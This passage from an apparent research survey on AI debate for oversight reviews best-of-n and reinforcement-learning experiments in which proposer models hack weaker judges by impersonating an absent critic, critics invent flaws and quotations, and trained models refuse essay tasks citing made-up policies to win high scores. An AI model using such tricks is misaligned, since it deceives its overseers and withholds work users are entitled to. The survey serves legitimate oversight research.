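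where α and β depend on the imitation. The score peaks at *d* = α/(2β). A better imitation raises the peak, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the peak grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the imitation.

Reinforcement learning moved the model much further than best-of-n for the same gain. But the two methods looked similar when Gao and colleagues plotted the true score against the imitation's score, though reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak. Arcadia Alignment therefore expects the slope of accuracy against win rate to be similar in training and best-of-n, with training reaching higher win rates, but warns that this is less clear when two players are improving at once.

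The analogy between best-of-n and training fails because best-of-n carries nothing over from one question to the next. Training changes the model, so if a confident closing sentence fools the judge on one problem, the model can learn to add it to every answer. Best-of-n finds the trick only if one of the answers drawn for a question happens to contain it. It may therefore understate judge hacking, as well as what an honest critic could learn, such as a more reliable way to find inputs on which a program fails. The researchers consider success with best-of-n necessary, though not sufficient, for success in training. "Necessary" seems too strong, since training might teach a skill that hardly ever appears in the original model's output.

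### The chance of picking each answer

Suppose there is a pool of *N* answers, ranked by the judge's score from 1 (lowest) to *N* (highest). Best-of-n draws *n* times from the pool, allowing repeats, and keeps the highest-ranked answer it has drawn. The chance that it keeps the answer of rank *r* is

(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above *r*. The second is the chance that every draw ranks below *r*, so the answer of rank *r* was never drawn. With five answers and three draws, the top answer wins with probability 1 − (4/5)³, or 48.8 percent.

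In this invented pool, the judge's favourite answer is wrong:

| Rank | Judge's score | Correct? | One draw | Best of 3 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | No | 20% | 48.8% | 89.3% |
| 4 | 0.7 | Yes | 20% | 29.6% | 10.1% |
| 3 | 0.6 | Yes | 20% | 15.2% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 0.3 | No | 20% | 5.6% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.2 | No | 20% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |

The average score of the chosen answer rises from 0.54 with one draw to 0.76 with three and 0.88 with ten. The chance that it is correct rises from 40 to 44.8 percent, then drops to 10.7 percent. Mild selection helps because it removes the two worst answers, but stronger selection mostly picks the answer that fools the judge.

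The formula needs only the ranks, so an experimenter can generate one pool and calculate the effect of many values of *n* without producing more text.

### Letting the critic choose as well

In a debate, the critic also has several possible messages, so the proposer should prefer the solution that does best after the critic replies. To find it, Arcadia Alignment works backwards from the end of the debate. For each solution, the critic picks the critique that most lowers the judge's confidence in it. The judge's confidence after that critique becomes the solution's new score, and the proposer picks the solution with the highest score.

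Suppose the judge gives a wrong solution, A, a 0.9 chance of being correct and the correct solution, B, a 0.7 chance. The critic has three critiques of each. The critiques of A leave the judge's estimate at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, because only one points out the error. The critiques of B leave it at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5.

| | Score of A (wrong) | Score of B (correct) | Proposer prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.90 | 0.70 | A |
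| Average critique | 0.63 | 0.60 | A |
| Critic takes best of 2 | 0.46 | 0.56 | B |
| Critic always uses its strongest | 0.10 | 0.50 | B |

The third row uses the same formula with the ranking reversed. With two draws from three critiques, the critic uses the strongest with probability 5/9, the next with probability 3/9 and the weakest with probability 1/9.

Adding a rebuttal lets the proposer answer each critique with whichever reply most restores the judge's confidence. This could save B from a false objection, but it could also save A if a reply persuaded the judge to ignore the critique that identified the error.

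### Results on code, puzzles and formal proofs

For each question, Arcadia Alignment generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This produced more than 52,000 pieces of text and cost about $500 per question. In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote them all and a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged them. The judge had to output "yes" or "no" for whether the solution was correct, and its score was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

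The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (programming-competition problems), ARC-AGI-1 (an earlier set of grid puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-2) and miniF2F-Lean (theorems to prove in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check). The researchers chose questions that Sonnet solved between 5 and 60 percent of the time, so that selection had room to improve the result. They measured the accuracy of the proposer's final solutions, whereas most earlier experiments measured the judge's accuracy. The solutions can improve even if the judge doesn't become more accurate, as long as it gives correct solutions higher scores on average.

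With the judge alone, selection raised accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 by about 20 percentage points. On LiveCodeBench, accuracy fell while the win rate rose, as in the invented pool above.

Adding a critic counteracted judge hacking on LiveCodeBench and Lean, lowering the proposer's win rate and raising its accuracy. The critic was instructed to argue that the solution was wrong and never concede, so it attacked even correct solutions. These attacks can still help the proposer choose well if they are more convincing, on average, when the solution is wrong.

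Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1 but lowered it on Lean, where the proposer's win rate increased sharply. Rebuttals barely changed the results in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, perhaps partly because their critic could agree with a correct solution. A critic that must always object will make more false objections, which gives the proposer more to correct. On Lean, the judge may have been unable to tell a sound defence of a proof from a confident but mistaken one, but the published results do not test this explanation.

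The same broad pattern appeared with several other debaters and judges, and on 30 questions chosen at random from those Sonnet sometimes solved. The samples are small, with ten questions in the main LiveCodeBench test.

### Why a stronger critic added so little

Using the best of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one had a negligible effect on accuracy in all three domains, and so did selecting the strongest rebuttals. On LiveCodeBench, selecting critiques seemed to help slightly when the debate included a rebuttal, but the uncertainty was too large to be sure. Selection also makes the estimates noisier because they depend mostly on the few strongest critiques in a pool of 50, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

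The ordinary critic was also stronger than it sounds, because its score for a solution was an average over the whole pool of critiques. A follow-up comment on the post reported that averaging over more critiques had a large effect, but using the same critiques to find the strongest attack had very little effect, except on LiveCodeBench with a rebuttal. The main benefit may therefore come from getting many opinions about each solution. A training run that drew one critique per solution would have much noisier rewards, although it could average out some of the noise over many updates.

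A toy experiment with pictures also suggests that averaging can provide much of the benefit of an opponent. In *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, the judge is a small image classifier that sees only four of a picture's 36 squares. A consultant names the object in the picture and selects four squares to support its claim. In debate, an opponent selects two of the four. The experimenters varied how hard the speakers searched for the best squares, from choosing at random to choosing perfectly.

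As the consultant searched harder, the accuracy of its claims fell by 3.1 to 22.8 points across six versions of the task, while accuracy in debate stayed roughly level. But averaging the judge's opinion over all possible sets of four squares worked almost as well as debate, which beat this average by less than three points at best. When the experimenters trained the judge on the squares that speakers actually chose, no version of debate clearly beat consultancy. The opponent seems to have helped mainly by keeping the consultant away from rare combinations that fooled a judge without this training. This is limited evidence about debates in words, since the speakers could only reveal squares, not explain them.

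Selecting stronger critiques helped on five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions. Arcadia Alignment attributes this to critics that calculated a counterexample, an input on which the program gives the wrong answer. On another question, even the best critic could not find one, and selection lowered accuracy.

One of the published examples is less reassuring than the researchers suggest. The problem is to find the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The proposer's program used a formula fitted to a single example. Two critiques tested the formula on a network with a centre and two neighbours, for which the program gives 6. The weaker critique also calculated 6, and the judge gave the program a 59 percent chance of being correct. The stronger one calculated 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

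The correct answer is 5. The walk takes one step to the first neighbour and one step back, then needs three more on average to reach the second, because half the time it returns to the first. The program was therefore wrong, but so were both critiques, and the winning critique made a mistake that favoured the right verdict. Selecting critiques by how well they persuade the judge cannot distinguish such a mistake from a valid refutation.

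Selection was more useful in earlier experiments by Elasky and Nakasako, in which debaters wrote four versions of each speech and used the highest-scoring one. On ARC-AGI puzzles, with GPT-5-mini debating and GPT-5-nano judging, this raised judge accuracy from 72.6 to 80.1 percent in debates between a proposer and a critic, while accuracy in the matching consultancies fell from 78.0 to 75.0 percent. A smaller Qwen pair showed a similar relative gain for debate. On code, however, selection favoured consultancy by about two points for both pairs. Elasky and Nakasako call the method a loose proxy for training because it left the solutions unchanged. The gains were in the accuracy of the judge's verdicts, so they do not contradict Arcadia Alignment's finding that stronger critiques failed to improve the choice of solution.

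### Extra thinking instead of debate

Debate adds a lot of text, and a proposer might do just as well with that much extra thinking. To test this, Arcadia Alignment had Sonnet write new solutions with a thinking budget as long as the longest transcript of a debate with a critique and a rebuttal. The judge then selected among these solutions without seeing any debate.

The extra thinking improved the proposer's solutions in all three domains. Debate still produced more accurate results on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but extra thinking did better on Lean. The researchers suggest that proving theorems depends more on a long, continuous line of reasoning, which a critic's comments on a finished proof cannot replace.

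Extra thinking puts more correct solutions in the pool but doesn't help the judge recognise them. In two of the domains, stronger selection by the judge still pushed the proposer towards convincing but wrong solutions. A critic doesn't change the pool, but it gives the judge better reasons for choosing between solutions.

The comparison favours debate in one respect, because the longer attempt at each problem was only as long as a single debate, while the debate scores came from thousands of critiques and rebuttals per question. One longer attempt was not enough to match debate on code and puzzles, but this doesn't show that debate is the best use of the same total computing power. The comparison also didn't include a proposer that thinks for longer and then faces a critic.

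### Debaters without hidden reasoning

Arcadia Alignment switched off Sonnet's reasoning for the debates because generating so many long chains of thought was too expensive. Without it, the critics had to start their visible arguments before they had worked out what was wrong. They often listed several supposed flaws, realized partway through that these were not flaws, and only then found a real one. By that point, the researchers say, the judge distrusted the critic.

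The results may therefore not carry over to reasoning models, which as critics could discard such false starts in their hidden reasoning. They might also calculate counterexamples correctly more often, so the strongest critique would more often be valid. But hidden reasoning would also help proposers, so it is hard to predict whether selecting critiques would then matter more.

The judge also could not reason first, because it had to answer in a single token. The researchers needed its exact probabilities, since a few yes-or-no votes would have left many solutions tied. In a separate test on LiveCodeBench, they let the Qwen judge reason before answering and took eight verdicts on each transcript. Reasoning improved accuracy when the judge worked alone, but hardly changed the results with a critic and a rebuttal. Judges in training would normally reason before giving a verdict, but the researchers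 did not run this test on ARC-AGI-1 or Lean.

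## Training debaters by reinforcement learning

Best-of-n leaves the debater unchanged, so it cannot show what a model would learn from many thousands of debates. To find out, Wells and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues trained debaters with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems in 2026. In both studies, the proposer's solutions became more accurate, but the critic also learned to mislead the judge. Kenton and colleagues solved this problem by limiting the length of critiques.

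Earlier training experiments, such as *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, gave each debater an answer to defend and measured how often the judge was right. In the 2026 studies, the proposer wrote its own solution, so the researchers could measure whether training improved those solutions.

### Better solutions and worse critiques

Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct to debate competition problems from the widely used MATH dataset, with a weaker model as judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the study compared debate with a proposer arguing alone and with training on the true answers. Debate made the proposer more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious critiques, and reward hacking worsened as training went on.

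The proposer's solutions can improve even while the critic is fooling the judge. Suppose a judge accepts 90 percent of correct solutions and 30 percent of wrong ones. The proposer then receives 0.6 more reward, on average, for a correct solution than for a wrong one. If the critic's bluffs reduce these rates to 40 and 10 percent, the judge rejects most correct solutions, but a correct solution still receives 0.3 more reward. Training still pushes the proposer toward correct solutions, but more weakly. The push disappears if the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects everything.

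Judge hacking by the proposer does more direct damage. If a proposer learns a way of writing that gets wrong solutions accepted as often as correct ones, being correct earns it no extra reward, and training reinforces that way of writing.

### The DeepMind experiment

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge, which they never updated. The problems came from a private collection similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students with whole-number answers. They used half the problems for training and half for validation.

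The judge solved 66.7 percent of the validation problems on its own. The debater started slightly below that level and overtook it after a little training, so there was no capability gap at the start and one of only about eight percentage points when debate reached its peak.

The experiment compared four ways of rewarding the proposer. In the names of the protocols, A is the proposer (Alice) and B is the critic (Bob):

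| Protocol | What decides the reward | Proposer earns | Critic earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The judge reads the solution | *r* | No critic |
| AB | The judge reads the solution and a critique | *r* | 1 − *r* |
| ABA | The judge also reads the proposer's rebuttal | *r* | 1 − *r* |
| True answers | A program checks the final answer | 1 or 0 | No critic |

Here *r* is the share of the judge's eight votes that favour the proposer. The two rewards add up to 1, apart from penalties for breaking the format or the word limit. The researchers used the true answers to measure progress but did not train on them in the first three protocols. Training on the true answers gives a rough upper limit for what training on a judge's rewards could achieve.

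One model plays both roles, with a different prompt for each. For each problem, the training procedure picks one turn of the debate at random. The model writes the earlier turns once, then writes several versions of the chosen turn, and the debate continues from each version to a verdict. The procedure updates the model only on the chosen turn. Training therefore compares each critique with other critiques of the same solution, which shows more clearly what made one succeed.

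This arrangement makes debate slower to train. In AB, only about half of each batch trains the proposer. The researchers also cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value because two players learning at once can make training unstable.

### Measuring judge hacking

A judge can be hacked without becoming less accurate overall, so Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares the judge's verdicts with the truth. Let *TP* be the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, *TN* the number of wrong ones it rejects, *FP* the number of wrong ones it accepts and *FN* the number of correct ones it rejects. Then

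MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. The judge in the earlier macro-F1 example, which accepted 55 of 70 correct solutions and 15 of 30 wrong ones, has an MCC of 0.29. Suppose the proposer learns during training to sound convincing, and the judge now accepts 68 of the correct solutions and 27 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy rises from 70 to 71 percent, but its MCC falls to 0.15 because it rejects only 3 of the 30 wrong solutions.

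The researchers define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's MCC during training. This definition covers both a critic that gets good solutions rejected and a proposer that gets bad ones accepted.

### Accuracy with and without a critic

When the proposer trained alone, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined, and the judge's MCC fell steadily. With a critic, the MCC held up for much longer. Accuracy peaked later but then stayed near its peak for many training steps.

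The peaks on the validation problems were:

| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic (A) | 3 | 72.63% | 71.74% |
| Judge and critic (AB) | 4 | 74.74% | 73.69% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.30% | 75.85% |

Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45 percent of the performance gap between training with the judge alone, which scored 72.63, and training with the true answers, which scored 77.30. Debate scored 74.74, recovering 2.11 of the 4.67 points.

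Small changes in the peaks would change that percentage a lot. It would be 23 percent if debate's peak were at the lower end of its interval, and 66 percent if the peak with true answers were at the lower end of its own interval. There was only one run with true answers, so the variation between such runs is unknown.

The researchers calculate a 99.87 percent probability that debate's peak is higher than the baseline's, but they warn that this is overconfident. The calculation treats every attempt at a problem as independent evidence, even though attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together because some problems are much harder than others. It also pools runs that were not exact repeats. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, whereas three of the four debate runs had different word limits and the fourth had a different prompt. The researchers checked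 that these runs behaved similarly before combining them, but seven runs are too few to show much about how results vary between runs.

Accuracy after the peak matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer with no answer key cannot see when accuracy starts to fall. If that developer trained without a critic, the model's scores from the judge would keep rising while it got more and more problems wrong. With a method that holds its accuracy, the developer doesn't have to stop training at the right moment.

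The stability does not seem to come from the two players repeatedly adapting to each other's latest strategy without improving overall. The researchers matched proposers from each stage of training against slightly earlier and later critics. Proposers improved until about 40 percent of the way through training, and critics until about 25 percent. Neither made consistent progress after that. The researchers don't know why accuracy levelled off below the result for true answers.

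### What a proposer learns when nobody answers it

One published solution from late in a training run without a critic shows what the judge was rewarding. In the problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on top of a secretary's pile during the day, in that order, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch.

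The proposer assumed that letter 9 always arrives after lunch and is the next one typed. That leaves only letters 1 to 7 uncertain, and each is either typed or still in the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it might arrive after some of the remaining letters have been typed. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and summing over all the cases gives 704 orders.

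Much of the solution was non-mathematical text in which the proposer wrote that Bob would say he could find no flaws, described what the judge would conclude, and repeated several times that the answer was correct and easy to follow. This protocol had no Bob, although the judge's prompt mentioned an absent opponent who would win if the answer was wrong. The judge restated the argument approvingly and accepted 128.

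This kind of impersonation appeared in about 90 percent of solutions when training was 30 percent complete and in nearly all of them by 60 percent. In other solutions, the proposer relied on an authoritative tone or declared the problem itself faulty. The judge's written evaluations also became less careful as training went on, even though its parameters never changed. They shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and increasingly repeated the proposer's steps.

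Kenton and colleagues think such tricks spread easily because a model can exploit one weakness in a judge on almost any problem, while a mathematical skill helps with only some. Two observations support this. The gap between rewards on training problems and new problems was much smaller with a judge than with true answers. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, training on true answers generalised much worse, but what the proposer learned from the judge suffered less. A few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could therefore affect a model's behaviour on many others.

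### What a critic adds

Solutions from debate training did not contain the fake reviews. The proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem faulty, but the judge usually worked through the solution and the critique step by step.

One debate with a 100-word limit was about a problem involving three positive numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. The sum of the fractions *x*/*y*, *y*/*z* and *z*/*x* and the sum of their reciprocals add up to 8, and the task was to find the smallest possible product of the two sums. The proposer worked out that the first sum had to be at least about 3.62 and calculated the product at that value as about 15.86. The critic replied that no positive numbers give a first sum of 3.62, because the cubic equation they would have to satisfy has only one real solution at that value, not the three required.

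The critic was right, and the true minimum is about 15.97. The judge tried at great length to find this minimum and failed, but it could test the critic's narrower claim. It worked out that the equation would have three real solutions at that point only if the sum were exactly 3, and ruled against the proposer. This is close to how debate is supposed to work, with a weak judge settling a hard problem by checking one disputed step.

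In the theoretical protocols, the winner of the last disputed step wins the debate, but here the judge has to decide whether the final answer is correct. Because a faulty argument can still end in the right number, a careful judge who has confirmed a flaw may have to solve the problem anyway. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this removes part of debate's theoretical advantage.

The critic also attacked correct solutions. On a problem about logarithms, the proposer solved a quadratic equation, checked both answers and dealt separately with a special case. The critic claimed that this separate treatment contradicted the rest of the argument. The judge went through the steps and found no contradiction.

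The critic's prompt made little difference. One version told it to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, and another told it to present the strongest evidence against every solution. Early in training, the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did under either prompt, because conceding earned it no reward. It mostly pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped, or quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real. The quibbles sometimes won a vote or two but seldom a majority.

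A developer would keep only the proposer's first answer, so a dishonest critic matters only if it makes that answer worse.

Kenton and colleagues also tried simpler ways to prevent hacking without a critic. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to hacking sooner than scoring each one separately. Asking the proposer to write in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made accuracy fall faster afterwards. In preliminary runs, neither debates that allowed draws nor debates with an untrained critic did better than having no critic.

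The untrained critic's failure is surprising because an ordinary critic helped about as much as an optimised one in the best-of-n experiments. The results may differ because the best-of-n scores were averaged over 50 critiques of each solution, or because a proposer in training can learn to defeat a critic that never changes. These runs were only preliminary, so the disagreement needs a direct test.

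### Long private reasoning and short critiques

The researchers limited critiques and rebuttals to between 50 and 150 words, and deducted more from a debater's reward the further it went over the limit. They did not limit the length of the proposer's solution or of any private reasoning.

They added the limit because debate failed without it. In preliminary runs, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to believe whoever wrote more. Kenton and colleagues report in their blog post on the experiment that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. If the proposer loses whether or not its solution is correct, training does not reward it for correct solutions.

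The judge's prompt already told it to ignore persuasive language and scrutinise the critique, because the critic had instructions to find flaws even in correct solutions, but this was not enough. Even with the word limit, critics used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the judge had to rule in their favour. They were more aggressive with a limit of 150 words than with 50 or 100, and occasionally dominated, although the proposer's accuracy remained stable. The researchers tested nothing between 150 words and no limit, so the length at which debate breaks down is unknown, and it presumably depends on the judge.

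Kenton and colleagues conclude that with current models, debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless the rules restrict the players. This qualifies their main result, because debate reduced hacking by the proposer only after the researchers had found a way to restrain hacking by the critic. They found it by tracking accuracy on problems with known answers, which a developer working on open-ended research would not have. That developer could easily notice a critic that won almost every debate, but might miss a subtler imbalance.

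The word limit also restricts honest critics. A missing case in a proof may take one sentence to point out, but an error that depends on several definitions and an earlier result could take a page. If the critic cannot explain such an error within 150 words, it will do better to attack something simpler, even if the simpler flaw doesn't affect the answer. The proposer would then have little reason to avoid subtle errors.

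The experiment is evidence that debate can work when debaters reason at length in private and then argue briefly. Long visible arguments made the critic more dangerous, so the experiment does not support using them. It also doesn't measure how much the private reasoning contributed, because no run varied its length.

### A judge that cannot reason first

Kenton and colleagues tested whether more debate turns could make up for a weaker judge. They weakened the judge by switching off its chain of thought and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. This judge could hardly solve the problems itself, so it had to rely on what the debaters said.

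Without a critic, the proposer hacked this judge very quickly. A critique raised both the judge's MCC and the accuracy of the solutions, and adding a rebuttal raised them further. Training against the weakened judge with a rebuttal produced solutions almost as accurate as training against the normal judge with only a critique. The weakened judge's MCC started lower but fell at about the same rate, which suggests that how fast a judge gets worse may matter more than how good it is at the start.

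In preliminary runs with the normal judge, a rebuttal gave no advantage. This agrees with experiments by Elasky and colleagues, in which judges that could reason rarely changed their verdict after the first critique. A rebuttal seems useful mainly when the judge cannot check the critique without help.

The problem in one debate involved two numbers for which *y* = ¾*x* and *xʸ* = *yˣ*. The proposer found the correct answer. The critic identified no error but hinted at one by urging the judge to look carefully at the proposer's use of calculus. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and explained what it was for, and the judge accepted the solution. Without that reply, a judge with no room to check the calculus would have had only the critic's hint to rely on.

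Most of the behaviour in these runs was less reassuring. Critics invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem. Nearly all their valid objections were about copying mistakes. Proposers replied in capital letters and made accusations of their own. Still, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw both sides' arguments than when it saw only the critic's. The researchers tentatively count this in favour of extra turns, but say they had hoped for better behaviour from the debaters.

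Extra turns can also slow training. In a separate self-play study from September 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that the proposer's accuracy improved more slowly when debates had more rounds.

### Debaters told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues next instructed the debaters to deceive the judge. The proposer had to solve the problem privately, then hide a subtle mistake that led to a wrong final answer. In some runs with the weakened judge, they also instructed the critic to bring about the wrong verdict by defending wrong solutions and inventing flaws in correct ones.

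At first the proposer gave wrong answers as instructed, but not skilfully. One problem asked for the smallest whole number *n* for which *n* and its square root, cube root and so on up to its eighth root, all rounded down, are all different. The correct answer is 4,096. The proposer tried five cases, found that none worked, and then answered 1,024 without giving a reason. Another proposer revealed its private plan by writing in its visible solution that it was supposed to give a wrong answer.

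Training soon overrode the instruction. Accuracy started much lower than usual but rose to a similar peak in each protocol. By the end, the proposer was solving the problems, because giving the right answer was an easier way to win than defending a wrong one.

The critic's instructions had a more lasting effect. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, the weakened judge kept believing it, and the judge's verdicts were worse than in ordinary debate. This is to be expected, because when the solution was correct, the critic was both told to invent a flaw and rewarded for getting the solution rejected. The reward gave it an incentive to change only when the solution was wrong. Even so, the proposer became about as accurate as it did against an ordinary critic.

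These runs are a mild test, as the researchers say. If a model deceives only because its prompt tells it to, any rewards that favour correct answers should change its behaviour. The proposer also abandoned its instructions when there was no critic, so the recovery is not specific to debate. But with no critic and the weakened judge, accuracy rose and then fell as the proposer turned to hacking, a decline that debate again prevented.

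### Convincing the judge of the truth

The critic's reward stopped rising fairly early in the main runs. To find out whether the critic had reached the limit of its ability, Kenton and colleagues trained it separately, using a fixed set of Gemini 2.5 Flash solutions and the true answers.

In one version, the critic was rewarded for saying correctly whether a solution was right. It learned to do this reasonably well, including on new problems. In the other, it had to convince the usual judge of the correct verdict by supporting good solutions and refuting bad ones, and its reward rose only slowly.

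So the critic could learn to recognise wrong solutions, but had much more difficulty getting the judge to agree. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have been too unlikely to change its initial judgement, but they did not investigate which explanation was right.

This is a particular problem for debate between reasoning models. Longer private reasoning should help a critic find errors, but it does not help the judge follow an explanation. Ordinary debate training also rewards a bluff that gets a solution rejected as much as a proof that the solution is wrong. If the judge responds more readily to bluffs than to explanations, the critic will learn to bluff.

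In this setting, the conjecture that lying is harder than refuting a lie requires that the critic can find the lie and that the judge can recognise the refutation. The separate training runs give good evidence that the critic can find lies on competition problems, but rather discouraging evidence about whether the judge can recognise refutations.

### Why the two studies differ

Wells and colleagues found that hacking increased during debate training, but debate reduced it in a later experiment by Kenton and colleagues, who attribute the difference to the earlier experiment being too easy. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems in MATH and the judge could already assess the solutions, so the debaters had little left to learn about mathematics. Kenton's group thinks this also explains the 768-token limit on private reasoning. In the group's own experiment at DeepMind, the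 debaters had plenty of room to improve at both solving problems and criticising solutions. The researchers also used stronger models and updated all of the debater's parameters.

This explanation is plausible. A critic gains less from bluffing if it can win more often by getting better at finding real mistakes. If the proposer is nearly always right, the critic has few real mistakes to find and can usually win only by persuasion. A critic with only 768 tokens to think with is also more likely to guess.

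But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the DeepMind critic did much the same thing before the researchers limited its critiques, even though those runs used the harder problems, the stronger models and unlimited private reasoning. The more likely common cause is the game itself. A critic that earns a reward only when the judge rejects the solution has no incentive to admit that a solution is correct. It also speaks second, which is an advantage.

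The two groups also emphasised different outcomes. Both found that debate made the proposer more accurate, which can happen even with a dishonest critic, as long as correct solutions still do better than wrong ones. They disagree mainly about the judge. Running the DeepMind debates on easier problems, or varying the length of the critic's private reasoning while keeping the word limit, would help to separate the two explanations.

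### Judges that reason, without an opponent

If judge hacking comes from a careless judge, a developer might do better to leave out the critic and let the judge think for longer. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general requests with no answer key, such as writing an essay.

They borrowed the design that Gao and colleagues had used to study best-of-n. A large reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9, and they treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges to imitate these scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first, having learned from examples of the large model's reasoning. The researchers then used each judge to train three language models, none of which reasoned before answering.

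The models in training hacked every judge that scored without reasoning first. They reached scores close to 9 from their own judge, while the large model's scores for their answers rose and then fell. Judges with up to 14 billion parameters delayed this but did not prevent it. When judges with 4 or 8 billion parameters reasoned before scoring, the large model's scores kept rising along with the judge's, slowly at first and then sharply after about 700 to 1,000 training steps.

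The sharp rise came from a trick in which the trained models refused the task and justified the refusal. For example, when asked for a 350-word essay on habits worth changing, one model produced a refusal that cited a made-up policy against essays and included a note praising the refusal. All of the more than 100 answers that the researchers read used the same approach. The large model gave these answers high scores, and still did after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against this pattern.

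The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares answers, this small Llama model scored 89.6 percent, just ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and a little behind OpenAI's o3, which scored 92.4 percent. It scored only 39.1 percent on the section with difficult practical requests.

The judge's reasoning therefore prevented errors specific to a small judge, but not errors that much stronger judges also make. Training looked like a complete success from the large model's scores alone. The researchers discovered the trick only by reading the answers.

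**How long the judge reasons.** Liu and colleagues also trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge to reason for different lengths:

| Judge's reasoning | Average length | Agreement with the large model |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 tokens | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 tokens | 86.0 |
| High | 982 tokens | 89.3 |

An agreement score of 100 is perfect, and 0 is the level expected by chance. Models trained with the low-effort judge showed the worst hacking of the three. The medium-effort judge did better, but models trained with it did not, on average, reach the large model's highest scores.

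Judges with high agreement scores could still be hacked in training. A 14-billion-parameter judge that graded answers without reasoning first, using marking criteria written by the large model, scored 89.7 for agreement, slightly above the best reasoning judge, and was still hacked. So was an 8-billion-parameter judge that scored 86.0 and had learned to reason by trial and error, without examples from the large model. A 4-billion-parameter judge that had seen the examples scored only 85.9, yet the models it trained kept improving by the large model's standard. Testing judges on fixed sets of answers may therefore miss weaknesses that a model would learn to exploit in training.

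The results are consistent with the DeepMind experiment. There, the normal judge reasoned step by step, but the proposer still hacked it when there was no critic. Removing the judge's reasoning made the hacking faster. In both studies, more reasoning by the judge slowed or changed the hacking but did not stop it.

A critic could have pointed out in one sentence that the model had not written the essay. The judge might not have acted on this, since it ignored explicit warnings in its instructions. A critic could also attack good essays, and essays have no final answer that researchers could use to check which attacks were fair.

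Liu and colleagues tested a limited form of competition, in which the judge compared two answers to the same request. The trained model learned to invent extra requirements for the user's request that its own answer met and its rival's did not. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as genuine, and the model scored 86.2 percent on Arena-Hard's difficult requests, compared with 86.8 percent for o3. Kenton and colleagues had also found that comparing two solutions made hacking worse. In both cases, the judge saw two answers, but neither came with an argument about what was wrong with the other.

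## Experiments on the prior beliefs of judges and debaters

Judges in the short-story experiments did not know the answer before the debate. Real overseers often already have an opinion, and a debater could win by agreeing with it even when it is wrong. Two studies measured judges' beliefs before and after a debate. Both found that debate moved people towards the truth while a single consultant did not, but the results with model judges were mixed. Another study tested whether models argue more persuasively for positions they already favour.

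### People with an opinion about the topic

In a paper accepted by NeurIPS in 2026, Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror-image molecules, 3D-printed organs and supersonic aircraft. For each topic, they wrote a true and a false general statement, then ten pairs of specific statements that depend on them. For example, the false general statement about supersonic aircraft is that nobody has built one that flies reliably. One specific pair is about American policy in the 1970s. In the true version, the government banned supersonic passenger flights, restricting an existing market. In the false version, it funded research, then lost interest because the idea was not viable.

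Participants chose the general statement they believed, then a specific statement, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Most then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of at most 100 words each, while others questioned a single consultant. Finally, they answered again. The five versions of the experiment produced 507 usable responses, and each person judged only one topic. These are the results for people judging alone, with counts worked out from the published percentages:

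| Protocol | People | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |

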